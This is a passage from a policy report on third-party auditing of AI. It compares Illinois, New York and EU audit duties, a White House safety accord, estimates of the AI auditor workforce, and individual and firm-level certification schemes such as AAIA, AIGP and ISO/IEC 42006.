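Law firms that compared New York's RAISE Act with the Illinois Act say that only the Illinois Act requires a yearly outside audit, though some accounts credit the RAISE Act with one too. Davis Wright Tremaine, which used New York's amended text, S.8828, lists the audit as a feature that Illinois added. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) states that the duty has "no analog in California or New York law". An early draft of the RAISE Act did include an audit, which probably explains the confusion. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* also suggests that advocates sought such a duty in the two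 earlier laws and failed to get it.

The difference between the states may matter less in practice. The same few companies meet the size thresholds in all three, and a Californian developer can't easily avoid the Illinois audit without withdrawing its models from Illinois. Anyone in California or New York can then read the redacted report online. But this depends on the Illinois law surviving, and Levi and colleagues point out that Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers.

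### The White House accord

The administration preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text, partly in quotation and partly in paraphrase. Each company promises four layers of control:

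1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as they should, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

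The arrangement resembles the lines of defence in an ordinary company, with an outside auditor added. The accord's phrase "operating as intended" narrows the auditor's job considerably, to checking whether a control works in practice and not whether its design is adequate. If Wexcombe signed the accord and intended its filter to block half of all dangerous requests, a filter that blocked half would meet that standard.

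The accord does not define auditors or independence and has no rule on conflicts of interest. Desai therefore warns that two developers could fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. The reported terms also do not specify how often the assessments take place, what the auditor may see or whether anyone publishes the results. The reports go to the board committee, although the accord says the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology.

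Eleven days earlier, the AI Evaluator Forum had published more detailed conditions in an open letter asking outside evaluators to be open about their methods, their findings, the access they received and the terms of their work. The letter welcomed calls by frontier companies to bring in outside evaluators. None of its conditions on openness appears in the reported terms of the accord.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court will enforce it. The companies were already taking some of the accord's four steps or had promised to (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing and cited recent hacking incidents involving AI. The signatories accepted that it may make sense to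 turn the steps into law over time.

### Deadlines without finished standards

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies and a government task force agreed on some, though Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as still "nonbinding". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the SEC, chairs the task force. Stan lists the commitments.

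| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee |

A company may hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to use. The two could sign a contract in December and agree on criteria in February, but if the contract fixes the price and length of the work, the auditor may not have the money or time to test the standards properly. The auditor could help write the standards, but it would then be judging its own advice.

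The accord is unlikely to replace the Illinois audit. The engrossed text lets a developer comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document only if the state has designated it. To qualify, the federal document must require independent audits on terms substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A voluntary promise that doesn't define an auditor would be unlikely to meet that test. The first audits under the accord may still be useful as the kind of trial that Levi and colleagues recommend.

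### A federal statute in draft

A binding federal duty would need an act of Congress. One candidate is the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft*, the GAAIA proposal in Fathom's comparison. It imposes no duty, because lawmakers circulate a discussion draft for comment before they introduce a bill. The proposal would allow court orders against dangerous deployments, a much stronger remedy than the fines in Illinois.

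A federal statute could strengthen or weaken the duty to hire auditors. If it required rigorous audits, Illinois could designate it as meeting the state requirement, and developers would need only one audit to comply with both laws. If it overrode state laws and required less, the Illinois requirement might end before the first audit was due.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires a high-risk AI system to pass a conformity assessment before it goes on sale. Under Article 43, the makers of most such systems can do this assessment themselves. Where the Act requires an outside assessor, it is usually a "notified body", an organisation that a national authority has designated for the purpose.

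| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Systems for hiring, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure, policing, migration or the courts | The maker |
| Biometric systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive traits or recognise emotions | The maker, if it has fully applied the relevant EU-recognised standards; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and many medical devices | Whoever those rules specify, which is often a notified body for riskier products |

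The middle row depends on standards that European bodies have been slow to finish. If no recognised standard or official substitute covers the requirements, the maker of a biometric system must use an outside body. Finishing the standards could therefore reduce outside assessment. For biometric systems that police or immigration authorities will use, a public supervisory authority takes the place of the notified body.

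In New York City, an outsider has to test Larkfield's hiring software every year, but only by calculating ratios for sex, race and ethnicity. In the EU, the software's maker could assess it alone but would have to cover much more, including the quality of the training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Job applicants would benefit from an outside audit with the EU's broader scope, but neither law requires one.

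A maker that assesses its own system under the Act must keep technical documentation, sign a declaration that the system complies and repeat the assessment after any substantial modification. Authorities can demand the documents and impose fines. But they will look at only some systems, and the maker's own staff first decide whether the evidence is good enough.

In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the systems in the first two rows, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, the Act will create little demand for outside assessors of high-risk systems, though companies that need a notified body would be wise to book one early.

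### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied to new models since August 2025. The strictest rules are for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, poses such a risk. Developers of these models have to evaluate them and reduce the risks, but the Act itself doesn't require an outsider to take part.

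A voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. A developer can skip the external tests if its model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the process, or if it searches early for evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and can't find anyone qualified.

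The second exception is realistic, since a developer can't hire evaluators who don't exist. But it also makes the commitment depend on how many evaluators there are, and a developer that would prefer not to have an outside evaluation has little reason to search hard. Suppose Wexcombe advertised for experts in biological risk who could start within a month and would give up the right to publish. If nobody applied, that would be better evidence of unattractive terms than of a shortage of experts, but a regulator would have to read the advertisement to know this.

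The code also covers the period after release. Signatories agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with few safeguards, and not to retaliate against evaluators who act in good faith. The Illinois text does not expressly guarantee such broad access to the model.

Under the code, evaluators measure what a model can do, while in Illinois, auditors judge whether a company has kept its commitments. A developer could therefore satisfy the code's external testing provisions without any outsider examining how managers used the results, or pass an Illinois audit without any outsider running a new test on its model. A developer that operates in both places may undergo both kinds of review, but they would be done by different people who have no duty to compare their findings.

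Signing the code is voluntary. Meta declined in 2025, and a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, compared with the $1 million that Illinois can seek for a first violation. The fine is for breaking the Act, not the code, so a developer would not be fined just for skipping the outside evaluators.

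## How large the shortage of AI auditors is

A developer that signs the EU's code of practice may skip outside evaluation if it searches for a qualified evaluator and finds none. The supposed shortage of AI auditors therefore matters in practice, but people use the word "shortage" for several problems. Employers may be unable to fill posts at the pay they offer, or may fill them with people who lack some of the skills. Or nobody may have defined the job well enough for employers to know whom to look for.

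There is little direct evidence of unfilled posts. The UK government reports in its roadmap that assurance firms, particularly small ones, struggle to attract and keep people with the right skills, but it doesn't estimate how many posts are vacant or for how long. The evidence of missing skills is somewhat better, since the same firms have trouble finding employees with the full range of knowledge the work is likely to require, including machine learning, law and AI standards.

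The best-supported claim is that the job itself is poorly defined. The government concedes that it is unclear exactly what combination of skills assurance professionals need. *Going pro* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute's report on professionalising AI assurance, describes the field as fragmented and the work as largely ad hoc. In *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, says the field lacks an agreed competency framework, clear career pathways and a professional body. Outsiders can check these gaps more easily than an employer's complaint about recruitment.

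The lack of a definition also makes a shortage hard to measure. A bank might advertise for a model validator, a hospital for a responsible-AI lead and Larkfield for a risk analyst, all to do much the same work. A researcher who searched for vacancies with "AI auditor" in the title would miss all three.

### What the UK market study counted

The most detailed figures come from Britain. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report by the UK's technology department (DSIT), estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the country, employing 12,572 people and generating £1.01 billion of gross value added. Gross value added is the value of what the firms produced minus the cost of the goods and services they used to produce it.

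The consultancy Frontier Economics made these estimates. Contracts Finder (2023), the government's procurement site, lists a £159,725 contract with the firm that was due to end in March 2024. The roadmap gives the £1.01 billion as a figure for 2024, but most of the research was probably done in the winter of 2023–24, more than two years before Illinois passed its audit law.

The government's roadmap refers to 524 companies in the market but also to 161 "UK-based assurance firms", and attributes the smaller number to the same 2024 research. The 524 consist of 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms, 84 specialised assurance companies and 33 companies that use AI and assure it in-house. The number 161 does not appear in DSIT's 2024 report, and no combination of the four groups adds up to it. A plausible explanation is that only the 524 include foreign companies that operate in Britain, but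 the roadmap doesn't explain the difference.

DSIT's estimate of 12,572 employees covers all 524 firms, an average of 24 per firm. Dividing it by 161 instead would wrongly give an average of 78.

Neither total is a count of auditors. DSIT counted firms that sell advice, training and software tools as well as those that examine other companies' systems. Specialised firms and AI developers account for 96% of the workforce, and a developer's staff can't act as independent auditors of their own employer. The remaining 4% comes to about 500 people across 215 firms, or two or three per firm. This seems low if the group includes the large accounting firms. The study also left out non-profits and universities, which do much of the work on frontier models.

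The specialised companies probably come closest to an independent workforce. They produced £0.36 billion of the £1.01 billion, so if their staff were about as productive as the average, they employed roughly 4,500 people. Some of them will be selling software or writing policies, so the number of auditors must be lower.

### Two projections for 2035

Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market*, from the same research, estimates that the market could reach £6.53 billion in 2035 if it keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many current barriers remain. The roadmap, published ten months after DSIT's report, puts the figure at over £18.8 billion "if barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed".

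That condition is about whether businesses take up AI, not whether anyone trains enough auditors. From £1.01 billion in 2024, the market would have to grow by about 18% a year to reach the lower forecast of £6.53 billion and by about 30% a year to reach the higher forecast of £18.8 billion. The roadmap does not show how the higher figure was calculated.

The £18.8 billion forecast is a poor basis for claims about how many auditors Britain should train. In the 2024 figures, each worker accounts for about £80,000 of value added. At that rate, the lower forecast implies a workforce of about 81,000 and the higher one about 234,000. The whole British AI industry employed 86,139 people in 2024, according to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*. To reach the higher forecast, AI assurance alone would need nearly three times as many, unless each worker produced far more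 than today.

### The skills an auditor needs

The government worked with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to find out what AI auditors need to know. The roadmap summarises the findings but omits how many people the researchers consulted and how they chose them. Its sources include a roundtable with assurance providers on auditing skills, and the findings also draw on official occupational standards and existing courses. If the roundtable supplied much of the evidence, the results partly reflect the views of employers who would benefit from publicly supported training.

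According to the UK government, the research found that every auditor needs to understand AI risks and how to reduce them, the relevant legal and ethical requirements, and the system's sector. Auditors must also be able to judge a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Governance roles require more leadership and strategy skills, while technical roles require deeper knowledge of complex AI systems.

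Larkfield's audit needed people to check the risk manager's approvals and to test the chat agent by attacking it. Under SFIA, an international framework of digital skills, auditors also need to be able to question a system in technical depth without being responsible for running it.

The mix also depends on what the auditor is examining. *Where will AI assurance skills come from?* (2025) reports on a panel held by ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales. There, the governance consultant Cari Miller divided the work into oversight, which covers policies and how the organisation carries them out; performance, which covers statistical tests of accuracy and robustness; and design, which covers how data flows through the system. Miller would have a data scientist study performance but suggested an organisational psychologist for governance, and called AI assurance a "team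 sport". An employer that advertises for one person to do everything may mistake an unrealistic job description for a shortage of auditors.

### Why firms train their own auditors

The Turing research found that assurance providers rely on in-house training because few courses have practical value for auditors and the relevant ones are expensive. Britain's occupational standards include the individual skills, but they don't cover AI auditing as such or set out which skills an auditor should combine. People who want to become AI auditors can take courses in cybersecurity, data science or internal audit, but these don't provide a clear route to a job in the field.

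EY, one of the largest accounting firms, has its own programme, Client Zero, in which staff try out AI on the firm's internal systems before EY offers it to clients. Gareth James, an EY partner, told the ICAEW panel that anyone who assures an AI system should at least have used such a system and been involved in building one.

A small assurance firm would find this much harder. Suppose it takes an experienced auditor off client work for three months to learn machine learning. At 375 hours and £150 an hour, the firm gives up about £56,000 in fees before paying for a course. If the auditor then leaves for a better-paid job with an AI developer, the developer benefits from the training. Each small firm therefore has a reason to let others train auditors, even when all of them would gain from a larger pool.

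In-house training is not by itself a sign of an unusual shortage, however. The UK government's *AI Labour Market Survey 2025 report* found that 88% of organisations in the wider British AI labour market use on-the-job training instead of structured programmes. It also found that 28% of organisations had missed or struggled with business goals because of technical skills shortages, but the survey covers AI work in general rather than auditing.

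### Forecasts from professional bodies

Estimates for AI governance, a broader field that includes the staff who write a company's AI policies and run its controls, are much larger. The IAPP, the largest global association of privacy professionals, predicted that "hundreds of thousands" of AI governance professionals would be in demand "in short order". It made this prediction while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, and gave no method for it. The IAPP offers a certificate in AI governance, so it gains if people believe employers need certified staff.

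According to the IAPP, privacy was already a growing profession when regulators began requiring organisations to appoint qualified people, and demand then rose far faster than the association had expected. Companies were still catching up long after the EU's data protection law took effect. If AI auditing follows the same course, a new legal duty could quickly create a shortage in a field that had looked adequately staffed.

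Pay would be better evidence than a forecast. If employers were competing for too few AI auditors, the auditors' pay should rise faster than that of data scientists and financial auditors with similar experience. Neither the IAPP's article nor DSIT's report includes pay data. The trade body techUK says the sector has a shortage of people with the right combination of skills, but it gives no vacancy or pay figures, and it represents companies that sell assurance as well as companies that buy it.

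### A worked estimate

A simple formula shows what the number of auditors depends on:

auditors needed = audits per year × hours per audit ÷ productive hours per auditor

This estimate uses illustrative inputs that no survey supports. Suppose an audit of an ordinary business system takes 600 hours, or just under four weeks for four people working full time. Suppose also that each auditor has 1,500 hours a year for audits, after holidays, training and administration. Then 1,000 audits a year would require 400 auditors (1,000 × 600 ÷ 1,500), and 20,000 audits would require 8,000 auditors.

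The table starts from a middle case of 5,000 audits, which requires 2,000 auditors, and changes one input at a time.

| Input that changes | Range | Auditors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Audits per year | 1,000 to 20,000 | 400 to 8,000 |
| Hours per audit | 200 to 1,500 | 667 to 5,000 |
| Productive hours per auditor | 1,700 to 1,200 | 1,765 to 2,500 |

The number of audits matters most, because a law can multiply it within a year or two. Productive hours matter least, because people work roughly the same number of hours a year. Hours per audit fall in between and depend heavily on what the law or the customer requires. If each of the 391 employers that students checked in New York had needed its own bias audit, and each audit had taken 40 hours to calculate the ratios, about ten people could have done all the work. If each audit had taken 600 hours, the work would have required 156 people.

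AI tools may reduce the hours each audit takes, but repeat audits after a change of model would increase the number of audits. The number of auditors needed also depends on deadlines. If 1,000 audits all fell due in the same three months, the work would need 1,600 auditors at its peak, and most of them would have no audits to do for the rest of the year.

Most of Britain's 12,572 assurance workers are not auditors, and many work for the companies that an auditor would have to examine. The total therefore does not show that Britain already has the 8,000 people needed for 20,000 audits.

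### Frontier audits need few people with rare skills

Far fewer companies need a frontier audit. Six signed the White House accord, and the Illinois law covers only developers above its thresholds for computing power and revenue. If ten developers each bought an audit for $1 million, the lower end of the estimate for AAL-2, and auditors charged $200 an hour, each audit would take 5,000 hours. All ten would need about 33 full-time auditors. Even if the audits took five times as long, they would need only about 167.

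Those 33 people are harder to find because they need different kinds of expertise. Brundage and colleagues expect that a frontier audit will often have to combine large firms, specialist evaluators and experts in subjects such as biological weapons or cybersecurity. If each audit needed 600 hours from someone who can judge whether a model would help to make a pathogen, ten audits would require the equivalent of four such experts. If only three were available and free of ties to the developers, they could cover seven audits, and hiring more accountants would not raise that number.

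AI developers want many of the same people and can often pay more. They may pay partly in shares, which a lead auditor should not hold in a company under audit. Brundage and colleagues want the body they propose for overseeing auditors to be able to pay more than government salaries, because it would be competing for talent while supervising a lucrative industry.

They also see universities as a large pool of potential auditors. Many graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors already have the technical skills and could use the extra income and experience, but they would still need training in how to audit. Cooling-off periods could put off researchers who hope to join a developer soon, unless the rules let them do narrow technical tasks.

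Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) raised the same problem for Illinois in a July 2026 newspaper column, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* They argue that the state's new law requires an audit while describing "a profession that does not exist". In the version published in The Korea Times (2026), they point out that the law asks for competence and forbids shared financial interests, but there is no licence, certification or registry for these auditors, and no board to discipline those who do poor work.

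The column is right about the missing institutions, but Illinois may still find auditors, because the law affects few companies and organisations such as METR already do parts of the work. The audit duty doesn't begin until January 2028, according to DLA Piper, almost 18 months after the governor signed the law, which gives audit firms some time to assemble teams. A more likely problem is that developers will find someone willing to sign a report, and the state will have no accepted way to tell whether that person was qualified.

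### The dispute over a shortage of accountants

Accounting firms could supply some of the auditors, particularly for governance work, but they may be short of people themselves. In ICAEW's *Is the world really running out of auditors?* (2026), Pascal Jauffret, the head of the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, warns that demand for large international audits is growing while fewer firms can carry them out. He says firms are turning to more lucrative consulting. Hilde Blomme of Accountancy Europe, which represents the profession, adds that the number of auditors is falling in many European countries, and that in some, more auditors retire than join.

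Others in the same article are less worried. Wendy Russell, head of audit at Grant Thornton UK, thinks few firms can do the most complex audits because of the scale and capability required, and that companies can choose good firms outside the four largest. Steve Neal, head of audit at the accounting firm Shaw Gibbs, says recruitment has been difficult since the pandemic but is now easing, as some larger firms let staff go. He also says many firms are taking on fewer trainees, which could cause a shortage later.

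All of these people work in the profession or represent it, and the ICAEW article gives no count of auditors or vacancies that would settle the argument. They are also partly discussing different things, since a country can have plenty of accountants but few firms that can audit a multinational bank. The same is likely to be true of AI auditing. When a firm lets junior staff go, some of them may become available to review approval records, but this does little to increase the number of people who can attack a frontier model's safeguards.

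### Legal liability and safe harbours

Qualified people may also decline the work because they could be sued. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors usually have far less money than developers or insurers, and may face liability out of proportion to their fees and their part in any harm. A developer could also sue an auditor whose honest report caused a backlash against a product or a fall in the share price.

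Suppose an audit of Wexcombe brings in $1 million in fees and $150,000 in profit. If the audit carries a 1% chance of a $50 million judgment, the expected loss is $500,000, more than three times the profit. A careful firm might refuse the job and audit a low-risk chatbot instead. Brundage and colleagues fear this result because auditors would avoid the systems that most need an independent check.

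They propose "safe harbours", which would protect auditors from legal action if they tested under disclosed rules, reported weaknesses responsibly, avoided taking or misusing sensitive information, and obeyed other applicable laws. The protection would also cover account suspensions, since a company's terms of service may forbid the kind of attack an auditor has to try. In a dispute, auditors would have to show that they had met the conditions.

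The main objection to a safe harbour is that the threat of a lawsuit also gives auditors a reason to be careful. If a safe harbour protected a negligent auditor, and the developer then escaped liability because it had passed the audit, people harmed by the system might have nobody to sue. Brundage and colleagues want any protection to avoid this gap. Their conditions seem a reasonable compromise for testing, where others can check whether an evaluator followed the rules. It is harder to decide when an auditor's mistaken opinion deserves protection, because the field has few agreed standards a court could use to judge the work.

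Developers can provide some of this protection without waiting for legislation. They can publish permission to test their systems, set up channels for reporting weaknesses and promise not to retaliate against people who find them. Such promises are easy to make and would help independent researchers most, but they wouldn't protect an auditor from a lawsuit by a customer or investor who had relied on its report.

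### Whether people are the main constraint

A sceptic could accept everything above and still doubt that the market is short of people. Frontier Economics identified four barriers to its growth, and a lack of trained staff was not one of them:

- information asymmetries, as when a customer can't tell a good audit from a bad one
- positive externalities, meaning that people who didn't pay for an audit still benefit from it
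- uncertainty about the AI market
- coordination failure, as when firms would all gain from a common standard but nobody takes the lead in writing it.

DSIT similarly found in 2024 that customers' limited understanding of AI risks and assurance held back demand, while a lack of standards and limited access to models held back supply. In its survey of business leaders, 94% were familiar with performance testing, but only 62% knew of bias audits and 35% of red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system.

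DSIT also estimated a gap of £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion between what the market earned and what customers might spend. DSIT presents this gap as room for demand to grow, so it doesn't show that auditors were turning away customers with money to spend. The upper estimate is also nearly five times the lower one, so the range is little help in estimating how many people to train.

New York City's experience fits the sceptical view fairly well. The main problems with its hiring law were a narrow definition, weak enforcement and auditors' difficulty in getting data, and training more auditors would not have solved any of them. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) also found that several factors limit both the supply of assurance services and the demand for them in that market.

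techUK disagrees about demand. It reports that investors, insurers and purchasing departments increasingly ask for evidence of assurance, and that the appetite exists but the profession to deliver it credibly does not. Conditions may well have changed since the 2024 study. But a customer who asks for "evidence" may accept a supplier's own test results or a completed questionnaire, which require no outside auditor.

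The sceptical view is more convincing for ordinary business systems than for frontier developers, where a lack of three or four specialists could delay audits. It also describes the present better than the future. If a new law raised the number of ordinary audits from 1,000 to 20,000 a year, the increase would require 7,600 more auditors by the estimate above, and few of them could learn the work before the law took effect.

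Better standards and access would reduce that number. Suppose agreed criteria and complete records cut an audit from 600 hours to 400, because auditors no longer had to define a serious error themselves or chase missing logs. The 20,000 audits would then need about 5,300 people instead of 8,000. A government worried about a shortage of auditors may therefore get quicker results by settling what auditors should check and what companies must show them than by paying for more courses.

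## How people and firms qualify to audit AI

Companies have few ways to check whether an AI auditor is competent before hiring one. Several organisations now sell certificates to individuals, and national accreditors have begun to approve firms that certify AI management systems. These certificates and accreditations cover knowledge of AI governance and the checking of company procedures much better than technical testing.

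### Certificates for individuals

According to ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified*, the Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) certificate is open only to people who already have an audit or accounting qualification. The AI Governance Professional (AIGP) certificate is open to a wider group, and IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) describes its exam. Companies such as PECB (2026) and TRECCERT certify lead auditors for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. ForHumanity, a non-profit, writes criteria for auditing AI under particular laws and certifies people to apply them. Its *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023) sets out the procedure.

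| Credential | Who may enter | What the exam covers | Practical test on a working AI system | Outside accreditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAIA | Holders of ISACA's CISA certificate, or of a listed audit or accounting qualification if they work in IT audit or advice | AI governance and risk (33%), AI operations (46%), audit tools and techniques (21%) | No | ISACA names none |
| AIGP | Anyone who pays the fees | Foundations of governance, relevant laws and standards, governing development, governing use | No | None, as of September 2025 |
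| ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor | Each issuer sets its own rules | Auditing an AI management system | PECB and TRECCERT mention none | UKAS for PECB, the American body ANAB for TRECCERT |
| ForHumanity Certified Auditor | Anyone who completes the foundations course and a specialist course | ForHumanity's criteria for a particular law or subject | No | ForHumanity names none |

An AAIA holder has an existing qualification in auditing or accounting and knows enough about AI to pass a 90-question multiple-choice exam. About 41 of the questions concern AI operations, according to the weights in ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* That part covers seven topics, including testing techniques and threats specific to AI. If ISACA spreads the questions evenly, each topic gets about six. A candidate could answer all of them correctly without having tried to make a chat agent misbehave.

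The AIGP is a certificate in governance, not auditing. Its exam has 100 multiple-choice questions, and the IAPP recommends at least 30 hours of study. One sample question asks what makes an AI system explainable, and the answer is that people can understand its input, output and functioning. Someone with this certificate should be able to help Larkfield write a sensible policy for approving changes to its agent, but has not shown they can audit the policy. The IAPP (2025) says that the AIGP lacks the ANAB accreditation that several of its privacy certificates have, but that it follows the same procedures for all of them.

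Accreditation of lead-auditor certificates is new. In September 2025 the UK government found that UKAS had accredited none of the organisations issuing certificates in AI assurance. PECB announced that UKAS had accredited its lead-auditor certificate on 18 August 2026. ANAB has accredited TRECCERT, which offers its exam online for a standard price of €699. Both accreditors checked how the company designs and runs its exams, not how well each certificate holder audits.

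PECB describes its accreditation as covering people who implement and audit "AI systems", but the certificate's subject is narrower. Lead auditors learn to check how a company manages its AI, so at Larkfield they would be well prepared to find the missing approvals but might not know how to measure the agent's error rate.

ForHumanity's scheme is the easiest to enter. ForHumanity describes the training as free but charges for certification. Students watch mostly recorded lectures and need 70% on the quizzes before taking a supervised closed-book exam. In the 2023 manual, degrees and apprenticeships appear only as possible future requirements. Holders use the credential in paid work. BABL AI's *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools* states that the firm's auditors hold ForHumanity's certificate for New York City bias audits.

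### What ISO/IEC 42006 asks of certification bodies

Certification bodies certify companies, and a personal certificate does not entitle its holder to do so. In July 2025, ISO/IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for bodies that certify AI management systems (ISO/IEC, 2025). It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems. The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's national accreditor, NABCB, reproduces requirements from both standards.

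Each auditor must have:

- professional education or training equivalent to university level
- at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems
- at least 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management systems
- at least ten days of auditing, or three management-system audits, in the past five years, with supervision by a more experienced auditor
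- up-to-date knowledge of AI and auditing.

Someone who had only passed an exam would fall well short of this. Most of the standard's other skill requirements also apply to each auditor, but a team can divide some kinds of expertise among its members. For example, only some members need detailed knowledge of algorithms and machine learning, though all must know the basic risks of the client's industry.

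Team leaders need experience under someone who has carried out at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few people had done so when the standard setting this requirement was published, and audits of information security systems can count instead until the end of 2027, two years after the year of publication. Until then, the leader of an AI audit may have learned mostly on information security audits.

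The rules on independence are fairly strict. A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management, or do their internal audits. It can teach public courses if it gives only general information. An employee who has advised a client normally has to wait two years before helping to certify it. These rules are clearer about consulting than the Illinois text on frontier audits, which forbids a shared financial interest without defining one. But the client can still choose and pay the certification body, which must show that commercial pressure does not affect its decisions.

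The first certification audit has two stages. The certification body then returns at least once a year and repeats the full certification before the end of the third year. A binding annex sets the length of an audit. The body may divide the hours among its auditors but may not reduce the total, so it has more difficulty winning clients by offering a quick inspection.

Clients must say before the audit which records they cannot show, such as source code or raw data. If the certification body decides it cannot audit the management system properly without those records, the audit cannot go ahead until the client arranges access. A similar rule would help an auditor of Wexcombe, since the company could not withhold its testing logs and still get a certificate.

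The certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. For example, Larkfield could not put a certification mark on its chat agent. In ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025), Esther Mallowah, the institute's head of tech policy, warns that people sometimes wrongly assume ISO/IEC 42006 covers all AI audits.

### How national accreditors apply it

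The certification body must satisfy an accreditor that it meets the requirements. On NABCB's form, the body lists the document that addresses each clause, and the accreditor's assessors mark whether it complies and add comments. A document review can miss bad practice, much as a well-written policy can mislead an AI auditor. The general standard also allows an accreditor's staff to watch a certification audit.

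UKAS had to develop its own expertise before it could assess that of certification bodies. In July 2024, it had six applicants for a pilot and was still deciding what skills its assessors needed, according to BMTA's *UKAS advances AI certification accreditation* (2024). ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) reported in November 2025 that BSI was the first body UKAS had accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS has since accredited two other certification bodies, ISOQAR and LRQA. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* says that the pilot has ended and applications remain open. UKAS now assesses applicants using ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 42006 and the general standard together.

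Accounting firms can take this route too. ANAB accredited Aprio, an Atlanta accounting firm, from 24 April 2026, according to INSIDE Public Accounting's *Aprio Earns Accreditation for AI Governance Certification* (2026).

### Three routes the UK government considered

The British government compared three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance. It could certify or register individual professionals, certify the processes that assurance firms use, or accredit the firms. In its 2025 roadmap, it gave priority to certifying or registering individuals.

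Certification lets people develop and demonstrate knowledge of a subject, while in registration an industry authority assesses their existing skills and experience against a professional standard. The government expects either one to help firms prove that their staff are competent and to give newcomers a clearer career path. It thought it was too early to create a regulated industry body because the field first needs a code of ethics, an agreed set of skills and better training.

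Process certification would approve a method, such as a firm's procedure for bias audits. The government had several reasons for waiting:

- It can be slow and expensive. Approval under the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of IT products, took an average of six months to a year, and many firms opted out because of the cost.
- Assurance firms often combine methods differently for each client.
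- Best practice is still developing, so a certificate might suggest a consensus that does not exist.
- A firm with a certified process would find it harder to update that process.

The government wrote that firms are difficult to accredit because their services vary so much that general requirements would be hard to write, and because few suitable standards exist. UKAS has since accredited several bodies, but for certifying management systems, the part of the field that already had a standard.

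Some of the objections to certifying processes also apply to certifying people, because an examiner has to treat certain methods as correct. Professionalisation is easier to begin, mainly because a code of conduct does not depend on settled methods. For example, auditors can promise to disclose conflicts of interest before anyone agrees on how to count a chatbot's errors.

Accountants already have a general standard, ISAE 3000, for assurance work outside financial audits. Mallowah says in ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) that the standard can apply to AI, though people disagree about whether it is sufficient.

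### The Cyber Security Council as a precedent

The government's model for a new profession is the UK Cyber Security Council. Cybersecurity had similar problems, including no universal professional standard, little public awareness of its careers and a lack of diversity. The council responded with the Standard of Professional Competence and Commitment, a framework for assessing people's skills, and defined specialisms within the field. Employers can use both to describe the specialists they need and to judge applicants.

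The council's framework is a real achievement, and AI assurance could use the same structure, with separate specialisms for reviewing governance and testing models. But the UK government gives no figures on how many people have met the standard, whether employers fill posts faster or whether security has improved. The precedent is therefore stronger evidence that a council can define a profession than that doing so improves the work.

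### The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium

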